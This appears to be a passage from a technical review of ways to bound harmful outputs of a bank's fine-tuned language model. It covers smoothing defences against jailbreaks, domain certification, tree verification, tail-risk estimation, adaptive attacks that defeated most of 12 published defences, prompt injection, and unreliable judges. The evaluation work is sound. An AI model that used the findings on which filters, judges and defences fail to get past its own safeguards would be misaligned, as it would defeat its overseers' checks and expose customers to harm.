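Both schemes are designed to reduce the damage that noise does to ordinary answers. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the system prompt intact, hide a random part of the user's message and take a majority vote. They first fine-tune the model with a LoRA adapter on messages with gaps, so it learns to recognise harmful requests from fragments.

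In their tests on Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when the system kept 70% of the tokens. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens at that setting, but their own proof doesn't support it. If the attacker changes $r$ of $n$ tokens and the system keeps $m$, a copy contains none of the changed tokens with probability

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{m} \bigg/ \binom{n}{m}$$

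The proof requires the gap between the two sides' shares of the vote to exceed $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem requires only $1 - 2\rho$, which is smaller by 1. For a single changed token with 70% kept, $\rho$ is 0.3, so the proof requires a gap above 1.4, which is impossible because the gap can never be larger than 1. This makes sense intuitively, because the changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, and if seeing it is enough to mislead the model, the attacker wins the vote. Even the theorem's weaker condition allows at most seven changes with the 100,000 samples used. The proof also covers only substitutions, although the stated threat includes insertions and deletions.

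The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, but the effect on answer quality is unclear. With 70% of the tokens kept, accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, though both seem to refer to the MMLU test. The second table shows the trade-off better, with accuracy falling to 65.8% when half the tokens are kept and 34.2% when a tenth are.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the question, then repairs the copy before the model reads it, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. If the vote favours answering, the system answers the original question instead of an altered copy.

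The new method preserves answer quality much better than SmoothLLM. On an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.6% without a defence, 31.3% with SmoothLLM and 58.0% with the best version of the new method. GCG's success rate against the same model fell from 19.4% to 1.0%. Attacks written in ordinary language were harder to stop. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 60%.

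The guarantee in the title is a conditional one. Lin and colleagues prove that the vote is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.98 for 99% safety with ten copies, whereas SmoothLLM's exact formula gives 99.4% at 0.8, so the theorem is valid but loose. It also does not show which prompts have a high enough $\alpha$. Lin and colleagues make another assumption about attacks, that $\alpha$ rises at least linearly with the amount of noise. The AutoDAN-Turbo results suggest that $\alpha$ is too low for many prompts.

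### Keeping a specialised model on topic

Domain certification focuses on the answer rather than the prompt, and aims to limit the probability of any given off-topic text, whatever the user types. It suits models with a narrow job, such as the bank's. Emde, Paren and colleagues presented it in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

The method needs a second language model, the guide, trained only on text from the domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt. It assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $G(y)$, which is high for typical bank correspondence and extremely low for, say, instructions for making a weapon. The main model drafts an answer with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and the system accepts the draft only if

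$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{c|y|}\, G(y)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $c$ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it drafts again, up to $T$ times in all, and then declines to answer.

In any one round, the system can return $y$ only if the main model drafts it and it passes the test. The probability of that is at most $2^{c|y|} G(y)$, because a text with a higher $L(y \mid x)$ never passes. Over $T$ rounds,

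$$\Pr(\text{the system returns } y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{c|y|}\, G(y)$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right side of the bound, so the bound holds for every prompt, including ones with a suffix or a fictional story. Suppose the guide gives a 50-token off-topic answer an average probability of $2^{-10}$ per token. With $c = 4$ and $T = 3$, the system returns that exact text with probability at most about $10^{-90}$.

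The bound is much weaker for off-topic text as a whole, because it applies to each text separately and there are so many possible texts that their bounds can add up to more than 1. The certificate also covers only a text's topic, not whether it is harmful. Advice on emptying someone else's account reads much like ordinary bank correspondence, so the guide may give it a fairly high probability.

Good answers can fail the test too. With $c = 4$, the main model can give each token, on average, at most 16 times the probability that the guide does. An answer that repeats a customer's unusual name or reference number may exceed this limit, because the main model receives the prompt containing it and the guide doesn't. A larger $c$ lets more such answers through, but it loosens the bound by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's length.

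### Calibrating a guarded generator

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer while the model writes it. A guard scores the text after each claim, which is roughly a sentence long. If the "safe" score doesn't exceed the highest unsafe score by a set margin, the system deletes and rewrites the latest claim. If it gets stuck, it disturbs the model's stored internal state to make a different continuation more likely.

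The guarantee comes from a statistical method called conformal risk control. The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guard's probability that it is safe. The system answers a set of calibration prompts, and a formula converts the average risk of those answers into an upper bound for future cases that holds with confidence $1 - \delta$. An average of zero on 1,000 prompts would give a bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence. A variant tests several settings of the system and selects those that keep the risk below a chosen level, correcting for multiple tests.

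The bound assumes exchangeability, meaning that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Ordinary customers' prompts may roughly satisfy this assumption until a new product or a fraud wave changes what they ask, but attackers' prompts won't satisfy it. Kang and colleagues also use the same guard to define the risk and to control what the model writes. If the guard misses a harmful answer, the system lets it through and the calibration counts it as safe.

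On answer quality, Kang and colleagues claim that, without the disturbed rewriting, the system produces each acceptable answer in the same proportion as the original model would. Their main condition is that an answer with an unsafe beginning always counts as unsafe. Even under this condition, their conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a model starts with either of two sentences equally often, and the guard rejects 90% of continuations of the first and none of the second. About 9% of the original model's acceptable answers start with the first sentence, but a system that rewrites only the latest claim will start with it half the time. The difference doesn't affect the risk bound, but the wrapper may change ordinary answers more than the theorem suggests.

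### What the bank would have to repeat

The bank fine-tunes its model again each month. The table shows how this would affect each wrapper, how much work the wrapper requires per request, and which changes it covers.

| Wrapper | Work per request | What the guarantee covers | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | About 10 model runs | Attacks that weaken as assumed when characters change | Attack success by number of changed characters, for each attack |
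| Smoothed detector | Up to about 100,000 detector runs | About two substituted tokens in a short request | Nothing, unless the detector changes |
| Random hiding of tokens | Several model runs, and 100,000 for a certificate | No substitutions with 70% of tokens kept | Refusal share for each prompt, perhaps after retraining on text with gaps |
| Disrupt and rectify | About 10 rewrites and 10 model runs | Prompts with a high enough refusal rate per copy | That refusal rate, for each attack |
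| Domain certification | 1 to $T$ drafts, each scored by the guide | Any prompt, for each off-topic text separately | Nothing for the bound, but how often good answers fail |
| C-SafeGen | A guard check after each claim, plus rewriting | Average risk on prompts like the calibration set | Average risk on the calibration prompts |

The delay alone may be a problem for the voting methods. Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per request with ten copies, against 0.7 seconds for a single run. With two copies, a request took 1.6 seconds, and the GCG attack still succeeded no more than 1% of the time on Llama 2.

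The domain bound still holds after fine-tuning because it doesn't depend on how the main model behaves. The system only has to use that model's actual sampling probabilities, including the effect of the temperature setting. If a bad fine-tune made the model more likely to discuss weapons, the bound for each text would stay the same and the system would decline more often. The bank would need a new guide only if its domain changed, for example if it started selling insurance.

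## How rare can harmful answers be shown to be?

The most direct way to bound the rate of harmful answers is to count them. The bank draws requests from its traffic, runs the fine-tuned model on them and has a judge check every answer. This works for models of any size, with or without a wrapper. The result is a statistical estimate in the sense used earlier.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose $n$ independent requests produce no harmful answer. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

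$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the simplest case of the 1934 Clopper-Pearson interval. With $k$ failures, the upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. One failure raises the limit from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and three raise it to $7.8/n$. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$ when there are no failures.

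If the bank checks 3,000 answers and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that is about 1,000 harmful answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the bank needs to check about 3 million answers, as many as the system gives in three days, and find none harmful.

To be likely to pass that test, a model needs a true rate well below the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly one in a million would produce an average of three harmful answers in 3 million, so it would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate must be about one in 28 million.

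Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. A model just above the limit passes by luck 5% of the time. If the bank retrains every month and all 12 models are just above the limit, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes.

### When the sample doesn't match the traffic

Like the calibration of C-SafeGen, this calculation assumes that live requests follow the same distribution as the sampled ones, but an attacker's requests don't. Suppose one odd phrasing always makes the model comply with harmful requests, and ordinary customers use it once in 100 million requests. A sample of 3 million requests would have only a 3% chance of containing it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can send it 1,000 times a day and get a harmful answer each time.

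The requests must also be independent. If the bank collects its 3,000 answers by running 30 prompts 100 times each, it learns little about any other prompts. Even if every answer is harmless, nearly 10% of all prompts could produce harmful answers every time, because a random sample of 30 would miss a group of that size about one time in 20.

### Following the most likely answers

For a single prompt, the bank can do better than sampling, because it runs the model itself and can see the probability of every token. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses these probabilities to explore a tree of possible answers. In the revised version of 2026, it works as follows:

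1. Run the model on the prompt. Each possible first token starts a branch.
2. Choose the open branch with the highest probability, which is the product of its token probabilities.
3. If the answer on that branch is unfinished, run the model once more and add every possible next token as a new branch. If it is finished, have the judge label it.
4. Repeat until no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, or until the budget runs out.

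Let $S$ be the total probability of the answers judged safe and $H$ that of the answers judged harmful. The rest is still open and could turn out either way, so

$$S \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safe answer}) \;\le\; 1 - H$$

Suppose a customer asks how to get into a relative's account. In this simplified tree, whole phrases stand in for tokens, and each rare branch has a probability below 0.01.

| Step | Safe | Harmful | Open | Bounds |
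|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt: "Sorry" 0.80, "Sure" 0.15, rare openings 0.05 in total | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| Extend "Sorry": the answer ends there 0.76, rare continuations 0.04 in total. Judge the finished answer | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 to 1 |
| Extend "Sure": "Sure, ask her to call us" 0.14, "Sure, guess her PIN" 0.01. Judge the first | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Judge the second | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

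After three runs of the model, the probability of a safe answer is guaranteed to be between 90% and 99%, so the probability of a harmful one is between 1% and 10%. These bounds carry no confidence level because the method doesn't use random sampling. They hold whenever the program stops, and more runs can only tighten them. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that builds the tree one model run at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs.

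A real vocabulary has too many tokens to follow them all, so BEAVER drops the least likely ones at each step and adds their probability to the upper bound, as if they all led to safe answers. This widens the interval but keeps it correct.

An earlier, cruder tool, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability and a maximum number, and groups the rest into a single state. It then checks the reduced tree exactly. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, only about 35% is left after ten tokens, so finding no biased text in the tree shows little about the whole model.

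### More prompts condemned than cleared

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks: leaking email addresses from a published company archive, completing C or C++ code insecurely, and continuing a toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which paired a request with an adversarial system prompt. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was provably below 90%, safe if it was provably at least 90%, and open otherwise. Added up over the five models, the results were:

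| Task | Longest answer | Risky | Safe | Open | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

BEAVER therefore certified just over half of the 4,500 cases as risky and just under a quarter as safe. The prompts were meant to provoke violations, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary use. On toxicity, the two Qwen3 models received nearly all the safe verdicts. The other three models received two in total, out of 900 prompts.

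"Safe" is also a weak label here, since it allows up to 10% of the answers to break the rule, or up to 100,000 bad answers if a million customers sent the prompt. To meet the bank's limit of one in a million, the threshold would have to be 99.9999% and the open probability less than one in a million. With Qwen3-4B and a tolerance of 0.0001, the open probability still averaged 15% on code and 18% on toxicity. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took five to seven times as many model runs and reduced the open probability by only 16% to 38%.

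Most of that extra work goes into showing that prompts are safe. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the code task, the number of prompts identified as risky rose from 100 to 108, and the number identified as safe rose from 24 to 93. One reason is that the program can sometimes classify an answer as harmful before it is complete, but can classify it as safe only at the end. For example, once an answer contains an insult, no later token can remove it, so every continuation counts as harmful.

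Compared with a sampling method, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts on toxicity, with less than a quarter of the model runs, and 1.2 times as many on code. But the sampling method was unusual because it also had to give certain bounds, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew and gained nothing from repeats. Ordinary statistics would have settled many of these prompts quickly. If two sampled answers are both toxic, the probability of a toxic answer is above 22% with 95% confidence, and if 29 are all clean, it is below 10% with the same confidence. At 32 tokens each, 29 answers take at most 928 model runs, fewer than BEAVER used on the average code prompt. BEAVER's advantage is certainty, which matters most when checking hundreds of prompts, because a 5% chance of error on each would add up.

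### Why longer answers are a problem

Verification took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once. All 300 prompts of a task took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card, or on two cards for the largest model. A bank could easily repeat this every month, but only for very short answers.

The amount of computation depends on how many unfinished answers have a probability above the tolerance. Longer answers spread the probability over more wordings. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the probability of the answer made up of those tokens falls below 0.001, the tolerance in the code and toxicity tests, after 66 tokens. At that rate, if the bank's replies run to 200 tokens, BEAVER would stop before finishing any of them, and the lower bound would stay at zero.

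Even refusals cause this problem, because a model can phrase them in many ways. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of its sampled chains of reasoning, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of those cases.

The certificate also doesn't cover harmful text after the first 32 tokens, because an answer that reaches this length limit counts as finished. When Nazeri and colleagues asked a model how to rob a bank, it wrote a disclaimer of more than 32 tokens before describing robbers' tactics.

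### A lower bound can condemn but not clear

In their July 2026 paper, Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. To find a direction associated with harm, they compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. The program then favours branches that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. Whenever the judge labels a branch harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total.

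That total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because it counts only some of the harmful answers. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

For the robbery question, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at temperature 0.4 gave no harmful answers in ordinary sampling. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, which allows about 35 answers, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the rate of harmful answers was 10%. With the same budget, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of 1.34 in a million. This result would refute any claim by the bank that the rate was below one in a million for every prompt.

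A lower bound below the limit doesn't show that the true rate of harmful answers is below it too; only an upper bound below the limit can show that. At temperature 1.0, the harmful answers the search found had a total probability of only 0.018 in a million, but the model isn't necessarily safer at that setting, because the search may have missed more of them. A lower bound of zero is consistent with any true rate, including 10%.

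Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, giving both matching budgets for each prompt. On toxicity, their version certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. Their version can't certify any prompt as safe. However, the comparison used the 10% threshold, and the method's search was designed for far rarer harm.

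### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues estimate what share of a whole distribution of prompts is risky by applying the Clopper-Pearson interval to BEAVER's results on a random sample. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 code prompts as risky, so with 95% confidence it would certify between 46% and 57% of all prompts in that distribution as risky. For email addresses, the lower limit was at least 42% for every model.

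The upper limit can be too low because open prompts count as not risky. Qwen3-4B had 54 risky toxicity prompts, which gives an interval of 14% to 23%, but another 104 prompts were open. A cautious buyer should use an upper limit of about 58%, which assumes that all the open prompts were risky too.

The distribution is a set of templates. Wadhwa and colleagues combined up to ten invented personas with short instructions, such as an order not to refuse, and inserted each instruction after any sentence with a probability of 5%. They used only one persona for email addresses. The certificate covers new combinations of these personas and instructions, but not other kinds of attack.

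Lumos, by Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for specifying such distributions. The user defines a graph in which, for example, nodes are questions and edges connect related ones. A program picks a random path, turns it into a conversation, sends it to the model and passes the answers to a judge. Because each run is an independent draw, the program can compute a valid interval from the results. The bank could write a graph of products, customer goals and pressure tactics once and reuse it to test each new fine-tune.

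The choice of input distribution can determine the result. Chaudhary and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, 200 simulated road scenes in which a right turn was always possible, and asked whether it was. The interval for the probability of a correct answer was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. An even mixture of the two conditions would have given a score of about 45%, far from the model's accuracy in either.

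They also ran BEAVER inside Lumos, with 50 prompts for each of ten distributions of privacy attacks. On average, the certified probability that Qwen3-4B would keep an email address private was between 52% and 76%. When they sampled one answer per prompt instead, the interval was 94% to 99%. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling settings, because BEAVER covered the model's full distribution while the sampled answers came from its default settings. The settings may not explain the whole gap, since at most 6 of 300 verdicts changed when Wadhwa and colleagues varied them for the same model on their own privacy prompts.

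### Estimating failures too rare to count

Several methods estimate how often rare failures occur without millions of samples, but their estimates have no guarantee and could be wrong by an unknown amount.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activations to get an unsafe version $Q$ of the original model $P$, draw answers from $Q$, and correct for the change:

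$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ harmful}]\; \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.1. About 50 of 500 draws from the unsafe version will produce the answer, each with a weight of 0.001, so the weighted average over all 500 draws is about 0.0001. Ordinary sampling from the original would need about 10,000 draws to see the answer once. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of this size with 500 samples. If the original model can give a harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

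Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study answers that are far too long or repeat themselves. The program runs a set of prompts, keeps the ones with the worst answers, creates variations whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times and a fifth of the last set crosses the final threshold, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and as few as 200 evaluations were enough in tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

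The method needs a graded measure, such as length, because it moves through intermediate steps, and a judge that only answers "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't provide any. The prompts are also made by picking random points in another model's embedding space and converting them to the nearest tokens, so they're unlikely to resemble what customers write. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment.

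Extrapolation goes further and predicts failures in traffic that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each test query, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a billion, the riskiest of 1,000 one in 100 million, and the riskiest of 10,000 one in 10 million. These points form a straight line on logarithmic scales. If the line continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a probability of one in 100,000.

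Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such regularity, but only if the larger set contains more of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries, not their kind. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but a newly invented attack would not follow the predicted trend.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, so that such forecasts become more accurate. Training splits each set of tasks into a small part for making the forecast and a large part that simulates deployment. A worst case can still be unacceptable even if it is predictable. The paper also objects that importance sampling and staged methods deliberately cause many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are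 severe. If the bank's agent can move money, the bank should at least run these tests on a copy of the system.

### How settings and judges change the result

BEAVER's main tests use the model's unaltered probabilities (temperature 1). Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B with other settings. The table shows how many of the 300 prompts were risky, safe or open.

| Setting | Insecure code | Toxicity | Model runs per code prompt |
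|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 | 1,134 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, at most 20 likely tokens per step | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 | 305 |
| Always the most probable token | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 | 27 |

Narrower sampling made most of the open prompts safe, but few of the risky ones. The bank's customers can't change the temperature, so the bank can verify its own setting with less work. The result would not apply to anyone who runs the open weights with other settings.

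The number of prompts counted as risky also depends on the judge's threshold. In an earlier test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 318 toxic prompts, 243 were risky when the toxicity classifier flagged scores of 0.4 or higher, and 201 when it flagged only scores of 0.8 or higher.

Errors by the judge also change the $3/n$ rule. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of the harmful answers, a clean sample limits the true rate to about

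$$\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If the judge finds 3,000 answers clean but catches only 65% of harmful ones, as the best of the three chat models in the earlier comparison did, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. With the model that caught 6%, the limit is 1.7%, or up to about 17,000 harmful answers a day at the bank. Both figures assume that the judge does equally well on the bank's own answers.

False alarms become the bigger problem in large samples. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a sample of 3 million contains about 300 false alarms even if every answer is harmless. Counting even one of them as a failure would push the limit above one in a million, so the bank needs people to read all 300 before it can dismiss them.

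## What can benchmarks, attack tests and audits establish?

A random sample of ordinary requests will probably miss the few that an attacker would use, so testers also look for failures on purpose. A benchmark is a fixed list of difficult prompts. In an attack test, testers search for new ones, and in an audit, they examine a model's training data as well as its answers. Any of these methods can prove that the bank's model has a weakness, but none can prove that it has no weaknesses. A strong search that finds nothing is still useful evidence.

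### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a tester thinks the model has some weakness with probability $w$, and that the search would find it with probability $q$ if it existed. After the search fails, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{w(1-q)}{w(1-q) + (1-w)}$$

If $w$ is 90%, a search with $q = 5\%$ lowers it to 89.5%, one with $q = 69\%$ to 74%, and one with $q = 99\%$ to 8%.

Testers rarely know $q$. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few clues. It compared an automated search with human contestants on the same selection of defended systems. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants, as a group, succeeded every time. A tester who relied on the search alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

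For a fixed benchmark, $q$ can also fall over time because developers train on data that may include the test questions, a problem Zhang and colleagues call data leakage. If the bank adds refusals to its training data, it should check that none come from the benchmark it will use afterwards.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The bank's model would face prompt injection if it read customers' attachments.

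The reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero, typically measured against a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an adaptive attack for each defence, which adjusted later attempts based on earlier failures.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
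| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen text | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Up to 95% for one, every case for the other |

Two of the prompt defences let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks. The reported attack success rate against one of the trained models was 2%, but it rose to 96% with the adaptive attack.

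The attacks used moderate budgets. One automated method made 160 attempts per test case, in 32 sessions of five, whereas the standard GCG attack takes 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix. In the human contest, over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges.

However, the attackers sometimes had help that a bank's customers wouldn't get. For example, the search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but not how difficult this was. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

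Studies from 2026 found smaller but still substantial gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, averaged the highest attack success rate against each existing defence. On Qwen3-4B, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same size as the bank's model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rates may be higher than on a full benchmark.

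An attack success rate depends on the model, attacker and budget as well as the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attack success against the PIGuard filter rose from 0.0% to 28.0% when the filter protected GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues bypassed the same filter 71% of the time.

Some of the advantage of adaptive attacks may come from trying more than once. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) separated the effects of repetition and adaptation on 96 cases in *AgentRedBench*, a benchmark from the software company StackOne. Repeated attempts raised attack success by 13.6 points, and adapting to feedback raised it by another 8.3. The second figure had a 95% confidence interval of −4 to +21, so the benefit of adapting is uncertain in that experiment.

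### A test protocol for the bank

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between things that aren't comparable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, blame small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges. A protocol that avoids most of these problems has seven parts:

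1. *State the threat model.* Say what the attacker can see and change: only the text of the conversation, the token probabilities too, or the weights. The bank's attackers can't download its adapter, but they can download the base model and practise on it.
2. *Use adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones.* In a few cases in *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so the bank should run both and report the higher rate.
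3. *Fix the budget in advance.* If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 2\%$, that is 2% for one attempt and 96% for 160.
4. *Test the base model in the same way.* Run each attack afresh against both models with the same budget, and compare them request by request. If the fine-tuned model alone fails on 30 requests and the base model alone on 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.
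5. *Repeat the test with different seeds.* Both the attack and the model's answers involve random choices. If the bank wants to judge a training recipe, it also needs several training runs, as explained earlier.
6. *Validate the judge.* People should label a sample of answers from the fine-tuned model under attack, without knowing the judge's verdict.
7. *Count needless refusals.* Dingeto and Leeney count a defence as successful only if the attack fails and the model also completes the user's legitimate task.

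Testers also need to run a fixed attack on the undefended system, because the attack may be too weak to show whether a defence works. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack in *AutoDojo* succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence would have appeared to work.

### When judges disagree with people

The near-chance performance of judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, mentioned earlier, is less alarming than it sounds, because the test left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. The paper compared four automated judges with people on answers from four open-weight models, but people labelled only the 6,642 answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these (22%) were actually harmful, though it swaps this percentage with the one for answers that were not harmful.

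Judges do much better on samples that include obvious cases. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 answers. It was also one of the four judges that did so badly above, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on which answers it is given. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, a judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers. The judge labelled 226 of them harmful and people labelled 186, so relying on the judge would have put the rate of harmful answers at 45% instead of 37%.

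Nearly all the errors in these two smaller checks were false alarms, but the bank can't treat a measured attack success rate as an upper limit, because judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, sometimes deliberately. A judge that works well on the base model's answers may therefore miss more of the fine-tuned model's harmful ones, making the fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

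False alarms do the most damage when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Even if the model never gives a harmful answer, the attack will then appear to succeed on 63% of requests. In one comparison in the paper, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms:

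$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \text{share of flagged answers that are harmful}$$

The correction requires people to check a sample of the flagged answers for each attack. It also doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge misses. Collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable. Adding more judges helped less than one might expect, because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some requests. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by checking all their successful attacks by hand.

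### Outages that look like successful attacks

A judge can also assess the text it reads accurately and still produce a wrong score if another part of the test fails. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The researchers train one model to attack the bank's guardrails, the filters around a language model, and reward it for each success. In early tests, a manual check showed that the automated scores could overstate the number of real successes.

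An attack test may report a misleading success for several reasons. A guardrail may be unavailable, or it may let everything through when it breaks down. The judge may misread an answer, or the system may score a correct refusal as a successful attack. The judge may also flag a real fault unrelated to the attack's goal. If the goal was to obtain a forbidden investment tip and the model revealed a phone number instead, the test has found a privacy problem but hasn't shown that the model gives such tips.

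To study this last error, Liu, Kemik and colleagues selected 274 attacks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had marked as successful even though its explanation suggested that they had missed their goal. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 verdicts and found every one wrong, but nobody else checked the review. A second judge model rejected 223 of the verdicts. These results don't give the judge's overall error rate, because the team chose cases that looked suspicious. The team also trained a small model to imitate Opus, and it reached 92.3% agreement with Opus. Since Opus makes mistakes, this doesn't show that the small model is right.

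Their system now first treats an empty answer or an unreadable score as a failed attack, then leaves it out of training and counts it separately. That seems right for outages in general. A filter that lets everything through when it breaks is a danger to customers, but the bank would fix it by repairing the software, and retraining the model wouldn't help.

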